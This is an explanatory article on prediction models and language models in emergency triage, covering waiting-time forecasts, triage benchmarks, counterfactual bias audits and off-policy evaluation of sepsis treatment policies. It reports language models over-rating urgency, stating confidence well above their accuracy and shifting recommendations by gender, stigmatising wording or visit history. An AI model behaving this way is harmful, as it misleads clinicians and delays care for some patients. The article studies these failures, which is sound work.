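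These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. The researchers removed 133,204 patients who left without seeing anyone, almost 7% of the total, and 13,612 very long waits, which they attributed mainly to data-entry errors. They also had no data on staffing or free beds. The triage category influenced the predictions most, followed by the hour of arrival and the average wait of the last four patients seen.

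That last figure, a rolling average, is a common way for hospitals to estimate waits, and it needs no model. Walker and colleagues found that, used alone, it consistently underestimated waits, and they advise against it. One likely reason is that it mixes patients of different urgency. In the two-class example, the doctor's last few patients will have waited 180 minutes on average, because a third of them were urgent, while a new non-urgent patient should expect to wait 257. Another is that when a queue is growing, the people at its front joined when it was shorter. *Characteristics and Admission Preferences of Pediatric Emergency Patients* (2023) reports that rolling averages at a children's emergency department were sometimes too short and sometimes too long, with larger errors than the alternatives.

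The two studies differ on how much more complex methods help. At the children's department, models built from many decision trees had about 18% less error than linear regression, a much older and simpler technique. In Australia, the two methods did equally well. *Interpretable machine learning models for prolonged Emergency Department wait time prediction* (2025) likewise found that five algorithms performed similarly on data from 177,665 American patients.

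The accuracy of a waiting-time model depends more on which hospital's records it was built from than on the algorithm. Walker and colleagues tested models from twelve hospitals, each at the other eleven, for a total of 132 pairings. The error rose significantly in 97 pairings, by up to 40 minutes, and fell in only 22. A single model for all hospitals in the state of Victoria was also less accurate than the local models. A hospital that buys a ready-made model should therefore expect less accurate predictions than the vendor advertises until someone refits the model to local records.

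### Missed long waits and false warnings

Wang and colleagues used Texas records from 2019 to 2021 to predict whether a patient at ESI level 3 would wait 30 minutes or more for an examination room. Nearly half did. The model's AUC was 0.81, and it missed 21% of the long waits. Crowding and the way the patient arrived were the strongest predictors. Of patients who came by ambulance, 17% had a long wait, compared with 61% of those who came by car. A yes-or-no label makes the task easier but treats waits of 31 minutes and five hours as the same, so the AUC doesn't show whether the model can identify the really long ones. The researchers also didn't account for similarities between visits on the same crowded evening, an omission that can inflate test results.

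The errors fell unevenly:

| Patients | Waited 30 minutes or more | Long waits the model missed | Short waits it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 44% | 24% | 25% |
| Black | 47% | 24% | 26% |
| Hispanic | 54% | 15% | 38% |
| Men | 44% | 24% | 26% |
| Women | 53% | 18% | 33% |

Uninsured patients, who also waited longer, show the same pattern as Hispanic patients and women. AUC and overall accuracy hardly differ between any of these groups, so those measures alone would not have revealed the pattern. The model ranks patients about equally well in each group, but Hispanic patients more often have features associated with long waits, so more of them score above the threshold. Based on the table, the model would warn of a long wait for about 63% of Hispanic patients and 47% of White patients. Changing only the recorded ethnicity did not change the overall error rates, which suggests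 that the difference comes mostly from other variables.

Wang and colleagues judge the model mainly by the long waits it misses, and on that measure it serves Hispanic patients best. Their example is a patient with appendicitis whom the model wrongly expects to be seen soon, so nobody steps in as the appendix gets closer to bursting. Whether the model is unfair, and to whom, depends on how the hospital uses its output. If a nurse checks on each patient the model flags, Hispanic patients benefit from the extra warnings. If the warnings appear on a screen in the waiting room, the screen will wrongly show a long wait to more than a third of the Hispanic patients whose waits are short, and some may leave. Separate thresholds for each group could bring the error rates closer together, but the software would have to use ethnicity, as the race-aware scheduler does.

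### Forecasting a crowd

Managers care less about one patient's wait than about how full the waiting room will be later in the day. Vural and colleagues predicted the number of people waiting six hours ahead, using records from 2019 to 2023 and data on the weather, public holidays and local football games. They compared eleven algorithms on sixteen versions of the data. The best algorithm was off by an average of 4.2 patients, against a mean count of 18. A random forest, one of the older methods, was off by 4.7. Forecasts of the next day's average were off by only 2.0, but a daily average varies much less than an hourly count.

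Errors were larger in the hours for which a hospital most needs a forecast:

| Patients actually waiting | Average error |
|---|---|
| All hours | 4.2 |
| 28 or more | 6.2 |
| 38 or more | 10.2 |
| 48 or more | 15.6 |

The count never went above 59, so most of the errors in the last row were probably forecasts that were too low. A manager who saw a forecast of 35 might leave the on-call staff at home and find 50 people waiting. Such hours are rare, so forecasting them accurately does little to lower the average error when a model is trained to reduce it.

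The pandemic affected the two kinds of forecast differently. Vural and colleagues left out the records from January 2020 to May 2021, and adding them back raised the error from 4.2 to 4.8 patients. In Australia, the error of models trained before the pandemic stayed within 6 minutes of its usual level in the first half of 2020. But attendance there had dropped, and the researchers caution that they did not test the models on a sudden surge.

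### Predicting critical illness

Models that predict urgency have looked better on past records than models that predict waiting times. Ashour and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of digital triage and reported a pooled AUC of 0.874 in October 2026, but that figure comes from only four of the studies. The AUCs in those four ranged from 0.860 to 0.894, compared with 0.740 to 0.797 for ordinary triage of the same patients.

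Part of that gap comes from the way the AUC treats ties. A nurse chooses one of five levels, so a critically ill patient and a less sick one will often both get level 3, and the AUC counts such a pair as half right. A model that gives the sicker patient a 6% risk and the other 5% gets full credit, even if no nurse would act on the difference. The comparison doesn't show how the model and the nurses would perform if both had to sort patients into the same five groups.

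The review attributes 94% of the variation among the four studies' results to real differences rather than chance, though this drops to 48% without the largest study, which used a national registry. For a new hospital, the likely AUC is between 0.80 and 0.92. All four studies appeared between 2018 and 2021, so they cover an older generation of models. None of them tested TriageGO, which nurses have used in working departments.

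A more serious gap is that the studies reported calibration too inconsistently for Ashour and colleagues to combine the results. A department that sets its alert at a predicted risk of 10% therefore can't tell from this literature whether the true risk at that threshold is 5% or 20%. The reviewers checked 14 studies of prediction models for bias and rated one as low risk, six as high and seven as unclear, mostly because of how the researchers had analysed and validated the models.

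The review's projection of 12 to 38 fewer missed cases and 45 to 120 extra false alarms per 10,000 visits depends heavily on how common critical illness is. Where a study gave no figure, the reviewers typically assumed 5% to 10%. At 5%, there would be 500 critical cases, and the model would catch an extra 2 to 8 of every 100, with about three or four extra false alarms for each. If critical illness were only as common as intensive care admission in the Californian hospitals, 1.3% of visits, the same improvement in the model would catch 3 to 10 more patients and raise about 47 to 125 extra false alarms, or more than twelve for each patient caught. Intensive care admission is a narrower category than critical illness, so the true number of extra false alarms per additional patient caught is probably between these two estimates.

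False alarms also make other patients wait longer. If the software wrongly moves one in twelve non-urgent patients into the urgent class of the two-class queue, those patients wait 28 minutes instead of 257. The wait for the remaining non-urgent patients rises to 277 minutes, and truly urgent patients wait 2 minutes longer. These delays are acceptable if some of the moved patients turn out to be seriously ill. If the software moves half of the non-urgent patients, urgent patients wait 45 minutes instead of 26 and the remaining non-urgent patients wait 450, which defeats much of the purpose of the urgent queue.

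### Language models on real triage records

This kind of excessive caution is a practical worry with LLMs. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients who came to a university hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. All seven tended to rate patients as more urgent than the hospital's doctors had.

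The researchers measured agreement with the doctors by weighted kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. A disagreement of two ESI levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 agreed most with the doctors, at 0.47, and GPT-5 in its fast "Instant" mode agreed least, at 0.18. GPT-5 in its slower "Thinking" mode scored 0.26. It rated patients as too urgent but also tended to predict discharge for patients the doctors had admitted.

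In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. Kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that led the model through the triage decision step by step came near the top of that range, which is close to the agreement between human triage staff. The prompt seemed to matter more than the size or design of the model. This casts some doubt on the low scores in Thessaloniki, where every model received the same short instruction and had to return the triage level, the right clinic and a decision on admission in one line.

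When the researchers in the German test repeated their requests, the answers varied substantially in 23% of cases. Nurses' judgements vary too, but a department that installs software partly for consistency would not get it. In the two-class queue, a patient whose rating switches between urgent and non-urgent has an expected wait of 26 minutes if rated urgent and more than four hours if not, with no medical reason for the difference.

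The models were also overconfident. The researchers compared each model's stated confidence with how often its urgency level matched the nurse's, and the average gap ranged from 10 to 36 percentage points. A gap of 35 points could mean that a model's stated confidence is 90% but its level matches the nurse's 55% of the time. If a hospital let the software handle high-confidence cases and sent only the rest to a nurse, a gap that wide would let many wrong levels through without a nurse's review.

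Both studies treat the level that staff assigned as the correct answer, so a high score shows only that a model agrees with staff. A model that matched the Californian nurses perfectly would miss the same 34% of critically ill patients. When a model disagrees with the nurses, it may be wrong, or it may have used information they missed, such as insulin on the medication list. The prediction models in the review by Ashour and colleagues avoid this problem because researchers judged them by what happened to the patients afterwards.

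Newer models may do better, but tests of them so far are smaller and more artificial. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, on 50 written cases in a single specialty. The writers of such cases decide which facts to include, whereas real triage records sometimes leave out the important fact.

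### When people can see the prediction

Tests on past records cannot show how patients will respond to a predicted waiting time once a hospital displays it. *Waiting for Dr. Godot* (2023) studied a group of emergency departments that began to show estimated waits online and in their waiting rooms. An estimate 30 minutes longer reduced the number of people waiting three hours later by 0.4. On the whole, patients responded as if they had a rough idea of how ill they were. But when the wait was very long, patients of all kinds stayed away, and the author warns that this may include very sick ones. A forecast of a four-hour wait can therefore do harm if sick patients believe it and stay away, and it can later look wrong because the people it deterred never joined the queue.

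Displaying the forecast might also make it more accurate. One of the twelve Australian hospitals showed predicted waits on its website and in its waiting room, and Walker and colleagues' predictions had the smallest errors there. They suggest that people with minor complaints chose to come at quieter times, which evened out the queue. This remains a guess because only one hospital displayed its forecasts.

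Out-of-date waiting times can also make crowding swing between hospitals. For example, two neighbouring hospitals might update their posted waits once an hour. If one shows 40 minutes at noon and the other shows 90, most new patients go to the first. By one o'clock the figures have swapped, and most new patients go to the second. *Managing Information in Queues* (2016) and *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) study this kind of queue mathematically, and the second proposes a new form of announcement to reduce the swings. Checking the accuracy of each posted figure at the time it was measured would not reveal the problem in this example, because each figure was correct then.

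Staff also respond to forecasts. The hospital that Vural and colleagues worked with plans to use them to open treatment spaces in hallways and call in staff before a crowd builds up. If this works, when the model forecasts 40 people waiting, the actual count will often be 30. Retraining the model on data from those evenings without recording the extra staff will teach it to forecast 30. The manager will then see no reason to call in extra staff, and 40 people will be waiting again.

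Past records also don't show how nurses would respond to a triage alert. If a model flags a patient whom the nurse left at level 3 and who then got worse, the test counts the alert as a success, even if the nurse would have dismissed it or seeing a doctor sooner would not have helped the patient.

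## Bias inherited from historical records

Hospital records reflect how people were treated in the past, when some groups received less care than they needed. A model built on those records can repeat the shortfall and still do well in accuracy tests, because the tests use the same records as the standard. Bias can enter through the label the model is trained to predict, earlier staff decisions, gaps in what a hospital knows about some patients, and the wording of notes.

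### Cost in place of illness

The best-known example is a program that US health systems used in the 2010s to choose patients for extra help with chronic illness, such as regular calls from a nurse. It scored patients by the likely cost of their care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared these scores with the patients' health in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

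The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to it. Suppose a clinic enrols every patient whose predicted cost is above $8,000 a year, and two equally ill patients cost $9,000 and $7,200. Even if the model predicted both costs perfectly, the clinic would exclude the second patient, so more data would not fix the problem.

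Changing the label greatly reduced the bias. When the researchers trained a model to predict active chronic illnesses instead of cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14% to 27%. They also worked with the program's developer on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%. In October 2019, the month the paper appeared, New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the program, and asked it either to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it.

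The same distortion could affect triage. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) warn that insurance, earlier emergency visits and access to a family doctor can both help predict patient outcomes and reflect unequal access to care.

### Past triage levels as the standard

Many triage models learn from the triage levels that nurses assigned, and the nurses' mistakes may affect some groups more than others. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, cites a study of Californian hospitals by Sax and colleagues in which Black men had a 41% higher risk of under-triage than White women. A model that matched those nurses' decisions exactly would reproduce this gap and still score perfectly on agreement with them.

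Such bias is hard to measure from records alone. Much of the research uses MIMIC-IV-ED, a public database of about 425,000 emergency stays at a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. Zhang found that White patients there were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same triage level. This may be because Black patients had less access to ambulances or because White patients were older. Triage levels also depend on nurses' judgement, so if nurses under-triaged Black patients, the comparison matches people who were not equally ill.

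Adjusting for age, vital signs and complaint rules out only some explanations for a racial gap in triage levels. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, point out that cases built from these records omit much of what a triage nurse considers, including the patient's general appearance, effort of breathing and ability to walk. A gap that remains after adjustment could come from prejudice or from something the nurse saw and did not write down. The absence of a gap does not rule out bias either, because if one group puts off seeking care and arrives sicker, equal average levels could mean that nurses are under-triaging it.

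Patients' later outcomes are a better measure, but still imperfect. Staff decide whom to admit, so admission can carry the same bias as triage. Deterioration depends less on anyone's opinion, but both it and admission to intensive care miss dangerously ill patients whom staff treated in time.

### Patients with few records

A model also learns less about groups with few patients in the data. In the 407,428 adult stays from MIMIC-IV-ED that Young and Matthews used, 58.6% of patients were White and 4.4% were Asian. A sample of 10,000 such visits would include 5,860 by White patients and 440 by Asian patients. If 1.3% of each group went to intensive care, the rate in the Californian hospitals, the model would learn the signs of critical illness from about 76 White patients and 6 Asian patients. Its performance on Asian patients would be just as hard to check. If it caught four of the six, its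 sensitivity would be 67%, and one more missed patient would lower that to 50%.

Some patients also have little in their own records. Someone who has moved between hospitals, or has put off care for lack of insurance, may have an empty history that the software can't distinguish from a healthy patient's. For example, the medication list of the woman with low blood sugar did not show her insulin. Audits tend to miss this problem because researchers prefer complete records. Aljohani and colleagues, for instance, audited 352 children's records selected for good documentation.

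### Changing one detail

A counterfactual audit avoids some of the difficulties of comparing different patients. Researchers change one detail in a patient's record, such as "man" to "woman", and count how often the recommendation changes. Differences in illness cannot explain a change, because the illness stays the same.

Researchers need to compare this count with the number of changes on identical reruns, because an LLM can answer the same request differently, as happened in the German triage test. If 12 of 100 recommendations change when the researchers change the gender, and 11 of 100 change when they change nothing, gender explains very little. A clear imbalance in the direction of the changes also points to bias, even when the total is no higher than on identical reruns, because random variation should make the woman's version less urgent about as often as the man's.

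Aljohani and colleagues ran each of ten openly available models five times on the same 352 records. Seven gave identical answers every time and two nearly did. The tenth, MedGemma-4B-PT, gave the same answer in all five runs for only 4% of records, so the researchers left it out of the audit.

A model can be right to change its recommendation when a patient's demographic details are changed. Race should not affect the urgency of chest pain, but age and sex can be real evidence about its cause. A model that put every patient at triage level 3 would pass a test for such changes, so passing does not show good judgement.

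### Swapping the patient's gender

Young and Matthews published the largest of these gender audits in May 2026. They turned records from the Boston database into short written cases, gave each patient an invented first name, and made a second version of each case with the other gender and a matching name. Five models then assigned an ESI level to both versions of 9,346 cases.

The researchers also tested a possible remedy, a "blind" condition with name, age and gender removed. The two versions of a blinded case should then be identical, so this condition also serves as a rerun test. The last two columns of the table follow from the ratios that Young and Matthews report.

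| Model | Level changed with gender | Level changed in blinded pairs | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 21.0% | 22.8% |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute any rate below 5% to random variation, and they conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender. The blinded pairs make that doubtful for Mistral and Nemotron, whose answers varied at least as much when the two versions were identical. Blinding removes information, which may itself make a model's answers less consistent, so the rates can't simply be subtracted from one another. A separate rerun test gave a rate of 0.4%, but it covered only Gemini.

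DeepSeek's urgency rating changed no more often when the patient's gender changed than when the texts were identical. The evidence of bias is that, when the rating did change, it was less urgent for the woman about twice as often as for the man. Among patients with chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman's version less urgent in 91 pairs and the man's in 10. Gemini also rated women with chest pain less urgent than men nearly five times as often as the reverse. These figures do not predict errors in a working department, because the researchers deliberately included many more of the most urgent cases than a hospital would see.

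A hospital that compared only groups of patients would probably have missed DeepSeek's bias. At each urgency level the model assigned, the hospital's admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Moving a few patients to the wrong level barely changes these rates. Suppose a model places 40 women at level 3, 43% of whom need admission, then wrongly adds four women from level 2, half of whom need admission. The admission rate at level 3 rises only from 43% to 43.6%, but those four women wait longer than they should.

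Gender can have a much larger effect in one type of case. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same invented case of persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and varied only the patient's age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room for young women in 6.7% of runs and for men of the same age in 96.7%. The figures were 6.7% and 66.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, and 0% and 23.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference disappeared at age 65.

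The models' explanations suggest why. For young women they favoured idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure inside the skull that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men they kept a tumour or other growth among the possible causes. Clinicians ordinarily use age and sex to judge which diagnosis is likelier, but the likelier diagnosis does not rule out the more dangerous one, and the models rated the symptoms as about equally severe in both sexes. Wong argues that triage software should judge urgency separately from the most probable diagnosis.

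### Frequent visitors and psychiatric patients

Jarrett and colleagues, writing in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, tested models against what later happened to real patients. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the method. The researchers used records from Stanford Medicine and the Boston hospital to pair patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival, though only one in each pair later deteriorated. Three openly available LLMs then chose which patient in each pair should have priority. Given only neutral clinical information, all three chose correctly well over half the time.

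The researchers then added a detail to the record and checked whether the model's choice moved away from the patient who deteriorated. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). A history of frequent emergency visits caused harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful change.

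These are the highest rates for any model and hospital, and they apply when the patient who will deteriorate has the label. In a real waiting room the other patient may have it instead, and the same prejudice then favours the right person. The overall number of harmful decisions would depend on how often each kind of patient has the label. The result is still worrying, because earlier visits lower the priority of a frequent visitor who is seriously ill this time.

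Stigmatising descriptions had a larger negative effect than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Tone does not explain all of this difference. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describes a different and more dangerous condition. If anything, injecting heroin that day is a reason to see the patient sooner.

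### The wording of notes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, isolated the effect of wording more carefully. They wrote one case for each of four conditions (sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia), then replaced neutral phrases with ones that doubted, blamed or insulted the patient. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same throughout. A man who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral version "is insisting" on it in the reworded one. The researchers also varied the patients' names, ages, genders and, for three of the conditions, race.

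All nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1, tended to recommend less treatment after reading the stigmatising notes. One stigmatising sentence changed the recommendations significantly, and further sentences increased the effect. Expressions of doubt affected treatment most. Recommendations for fibromyalgia changed more than those for any other condition, perhaps because no blood test or scan confirms it, so the decision depends largely on whether the reader believes the patient.

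The score that Huang and colleagues used gives more points for more treatment. For the man with sickle cell disease, the highest of three opioid options earned full marks, though it isn't necessarily the right dose. The experiment therefore shows that wording changes the decision, but not which decision was correct. Huang and colleagues also found that wording had a much larger effect than demographic details, but the comparison is slightly uneven because the notes contained up to 21 stigmatising phrases, while race or gender appeared as a single fact.

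Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which doctors responded to such notes in a similar way. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* describes how hospital staff copy terms such as "non-compliant" or "drug addict" from one note into the next, where other clinicians read them. A model that summarises the record years later could count one irritated remark, copied ten times, as ten separate observations.

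### Why the studies disagree about race and gender

Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent harm from race, but other audits have found strong effects, sometimes in unexpected directions. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) reports an October 2026 experiment in which twenty "teams" of openly available models discussed cases from the Boston database. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated patients described as Black as more urgent than otherwise identical patients, and in the other three runs there was no difference.

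The two results are compatible because the studies count different things. Jarrett and colleagues counted a change as harmful only if the patient who later deteriorated lost priority. If a model moved Black patients up, a Black patient at risk would rarely lose priority. Aljohani and colleagues counted any change of level in either direction, which gives much higher figures. A change of one level may also leave the order of two patients unchanged.

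The choice of baseline also affects the results. Aljohani and colleagues compared each record with a version that had no social information, so part of the effect came from adding an extra line. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, adding "commercially insured" changed the level in 19.9% of records and adding "uninsured" changed it in 19.6%. Zhang found something similar when he tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 220 visits with 32 kinds of added detail. Some details moved the urgency level in the same direction whether the wording was favourable or unfavourable.

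Qwen2.5-7B rated children with stable housing as less urgent than before in 18% of records and as more urgent in under 1%. For children with unstable housing or none, it lowered the urgency in 3% of records and raised it in 16%. So this model gave higher priority to the disadvantaged group, as the teams in the other October experiment did.

For other decisions, models have favoured better-off patients. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, which Omar and colleagues published in April 2025. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, the models advised CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as the cases warranted. Newer models have since replaced those tested. A model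 could still rate a poor patient as urgent and then recommend fewer scans, and an audit of triage alone would miss the difference in scans.

Models differ so much that one model's result is a poor guide to another's. Adding a demographic detail changed the level in about 11% of records with MedLLaMA2-7B, 53% with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B and 72% with MedGemma-27B-Text, which Google trained for medical text. Neither size nor medical training reliably made a model more consistent. All of these models were instructed to ignore race, language, insurance and similar details, but the instruction did not work for most of them.

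The choice of cases explains much of the remaining difference between the findings. In Wong's single case, gender points to a particular diagnosis, whereas an average over thousands of cases includes some, such as sprained ankles, where gender hardly matters. Young and Matthews report that *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) changed sex and race together and found preferences only in certain clinical situations. Invented cases can show that such a preference exists, but records from real patients are needed to estimate how many people it would affect.

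Some findings still conflict. Wong found the bias in young women and none at 65. In the audit by Young and Matthews, Gemini 3 Flash was slightly biased against men under 45, but among patients 65 and over, the woman fared worse twice as often as the man. The two studies used different versions of Gemini and different cases, and nobody has tested both versions on both sets of cases.

### Remedies and their results

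Hiding the patient's identity is the simplest remedy, and a blinded model passes a gender-swap test almost automatically because the gender has been removed. DeepSeek's ratio of changes against women to changes against men fell from 2.15 to 1.00 with blinding, as it had to if the two texts were identical. The test therefore can't show whether blinding makes triage fairer for real women, since other details may reveal gender, as they did race in the scheduling software. Zhang found that GPT-4o mini treats arrival by ambulance as a sign of urgency, which could favour White patients even if the software never saw anyone's race.

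Blinding also reduced the models' agreement with the nurses. Weighted kappa fell only from 0.60 to 0.58 for Gemini, but from 0.44 to 0.21 for Nemotron. Part of the drop may come from removing age, which a triage nurse needs to know.

Telling a model to disregard demographics had mixed results. Gemini's imbalance against women shrank from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of agreement, but DeepSeek's hardly changed. The share of cases whose level changed with gender rose from 10% to 38% with GPT-4.1 Nano and from 13% to 34% with Mistral. Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction draws attention to the details it is meant to exclude. The longer prompt may also have made the answers less stable in general, but there were no reruns under the same instruction to test this.

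Asking models to reason step by step has had mixed results. In the gender audit, it lowered all five models' agreement with nurses, and Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1. Young and Matthews think the models treated every risk they listed as another reason for urgency. The software that extracts the level from a longer answer could also have caused Gemini's result. Benning and colleagues got their best results from a prompt that led the model through the triage decision in order. Huang and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort instead of changing the prompt, which reduced the effect of stigmatising language but did not remove it. This helped least when the notes contained many stigmatising phrases.

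Huang and colleagues also asked models to rewrite a note in neutral language before making a decision. This worked less well than extra reasoning, apparently because the models failed to recognise much of the stigmatising language that influenced them. A model trained for the purpose may do better. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 identified intensive care notes containing stigmatising language with 97% accuracy, and did about as well on notes from another health system. That study measured only detection, so it is still unknown whether flagging or rewriting the notes would improve recommendations.

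Further training on triage cases gave the largest improvement in an audit. Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 cases with triage levels assigned by nurses, and the share of recommendations that changed when a detail was added fell from 16.0% to 5.3%. To check that the model still reacted to new information, they added serious symptoms. The trained model raised the urgency of every child described as having a seizure, compared with 86% for the original model. Its recommendations were also stable on 245 cases in the style of the ESI handbook, but its training had included 245 cases of the same kind, so that may not be an independent test.

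The trained model was still somewhat sensitive to crowding, which is no reason to consider a child less ill. It lowered the urgency in 10.5% of records when the researchers added that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend, compared with 6.5% for a weekday.

Training of this kind also can't correct the nurses' bias, because the model learns from the levels they assigned. Suppose nurses have long underrated asthma attacks, and asthma is more common among children from poor neighbourhoods. The model would learn to underrate asthma attacks in everyone, so those children would wait too long more often than others. Changing the neighbourhood in a record would not change the recommendation, so the model would still pass the counterfactual audit.

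## Treatment policies learned from past care

A triage model that learns from nurses' decisions can at best match the nurses. Some treatment software is designed to do better than the clinicians whose records it learns from. It uses reinforcement learning and may recommend treatments that most doctors did not choose. The double-booking program described earlier learned from simulated patients, but nobody can let software experiment with drug doses on critically ill people, so treatment software usually learns only from records of past care.

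### The AI Clinician

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, an infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors raise a septic patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they often don't know how much of each a patient needs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described software that learned doses from a Boston hospital's intensive care records in their 2018 paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built and selected the model using 17,083 admissions and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US units.

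The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step by 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, called states, and the software treats all patients in a state as alike. An action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 choices. The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

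To find the best policy, the software counts how often each action moved patients from one state to another. Suppose 100 patients in one state received a low dose of vasopressor. Sixty moved to a state from which 90% survive and 40 to a state from which 50% survive, so their expected survival is 74%. Of another 100 patients in the same starting state who received none, 30 moved to the better state and 70 to the worse one, so their expected survival is 62%. The software therefore chooses the low dose. Survival from the later states depends on the doses chosen there, so the software repeats the calculation for all 750 states until the choices stop changing.

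The resulting policy gave less fluid than doctors did and used vasopressors more often, 30% of the time instead of 17%. On the test records, its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. If we ignore a small discount for later rewards, these values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. That would be an extraordinary improvement in sepsis care, where Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to develop new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. Imperial College London's press article, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* (Wighton), reported that the technology "was found to predict the best treatment strategy for patients", although no doctor had yet used its recommendations to treat a patient.

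### Judging a policy without using it

Estimating the value of one policy from patients treated under another is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimate for N patients as

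V = (1/N) × the sum over patients of w × R

Here R is the patient's reward and w is the patient's weight, which is a product of one ratio for each step of the stay:

w = product over steps of [π_new(action | state) / π_doctors(action | state)]

Each ratio divides the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient received by the probability that doctors would choose it. If the new policy always gives a drug that doctors give half the time, a patient who did not receive the drug has a weight of zero, and a patient who did has a weight of two, because they also represent a similar patient who did not.

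The weights become extreme over a long stay. Suppose doctors choose the policy's action with probability 0.3 at each of ten independent steps. A patient's whole treatment then matches the policy with probability 0.3^10, or about 0.000006, so a database of 20,000 patients would contain about 0.1 full matches on average. Nearly nine out of ten such databases would contain no match, and the estimate would be zero however good or bad the policy was. If one patient did match, their weight would be about 169,000. The estimate would then be about +850 if that patient lived and −850 if they died, on a scale from −100 to +100. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many databases would be correct, but researchers usually have only one or two.

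Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate on the scale, but if only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome. They also softened the policy so that it chose its preferred action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 otherwise, which gives partial matches some weight. In the ten-step example, if doctors choose equally among the other 24 actions, each mismatch makes a patient's weight 231 times smaller than a match would. About three of the 20,000 patients would match in at least nine steps, and they would usually have almost all the weight.

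A doctor who gives a low dose at noon will often give it again at four, so real databases contain more matches than they would if each decision were independent, but matches are still rare. Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski, learned a similar sepsis policy from the Boston records and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short treatment is easier to match. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

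The patients whose treatment matches the policy can also be healthier than the rest. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients are mildly ill and receive no drugs, and 3 of them die. The other 40 are severely ill and all receive drugs, and 16 die. A policy of never giving drugs matches only the first group, so its estimated death rate is 5%, compared with the actual rate of 19% among all 100 patients. With one weighted method, Gottesman and colleagues found that never treating anyone appeared better than both the doctors' treatment and the learned policy. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns of the same effect and doesn't use statistical off-policy evaluation.

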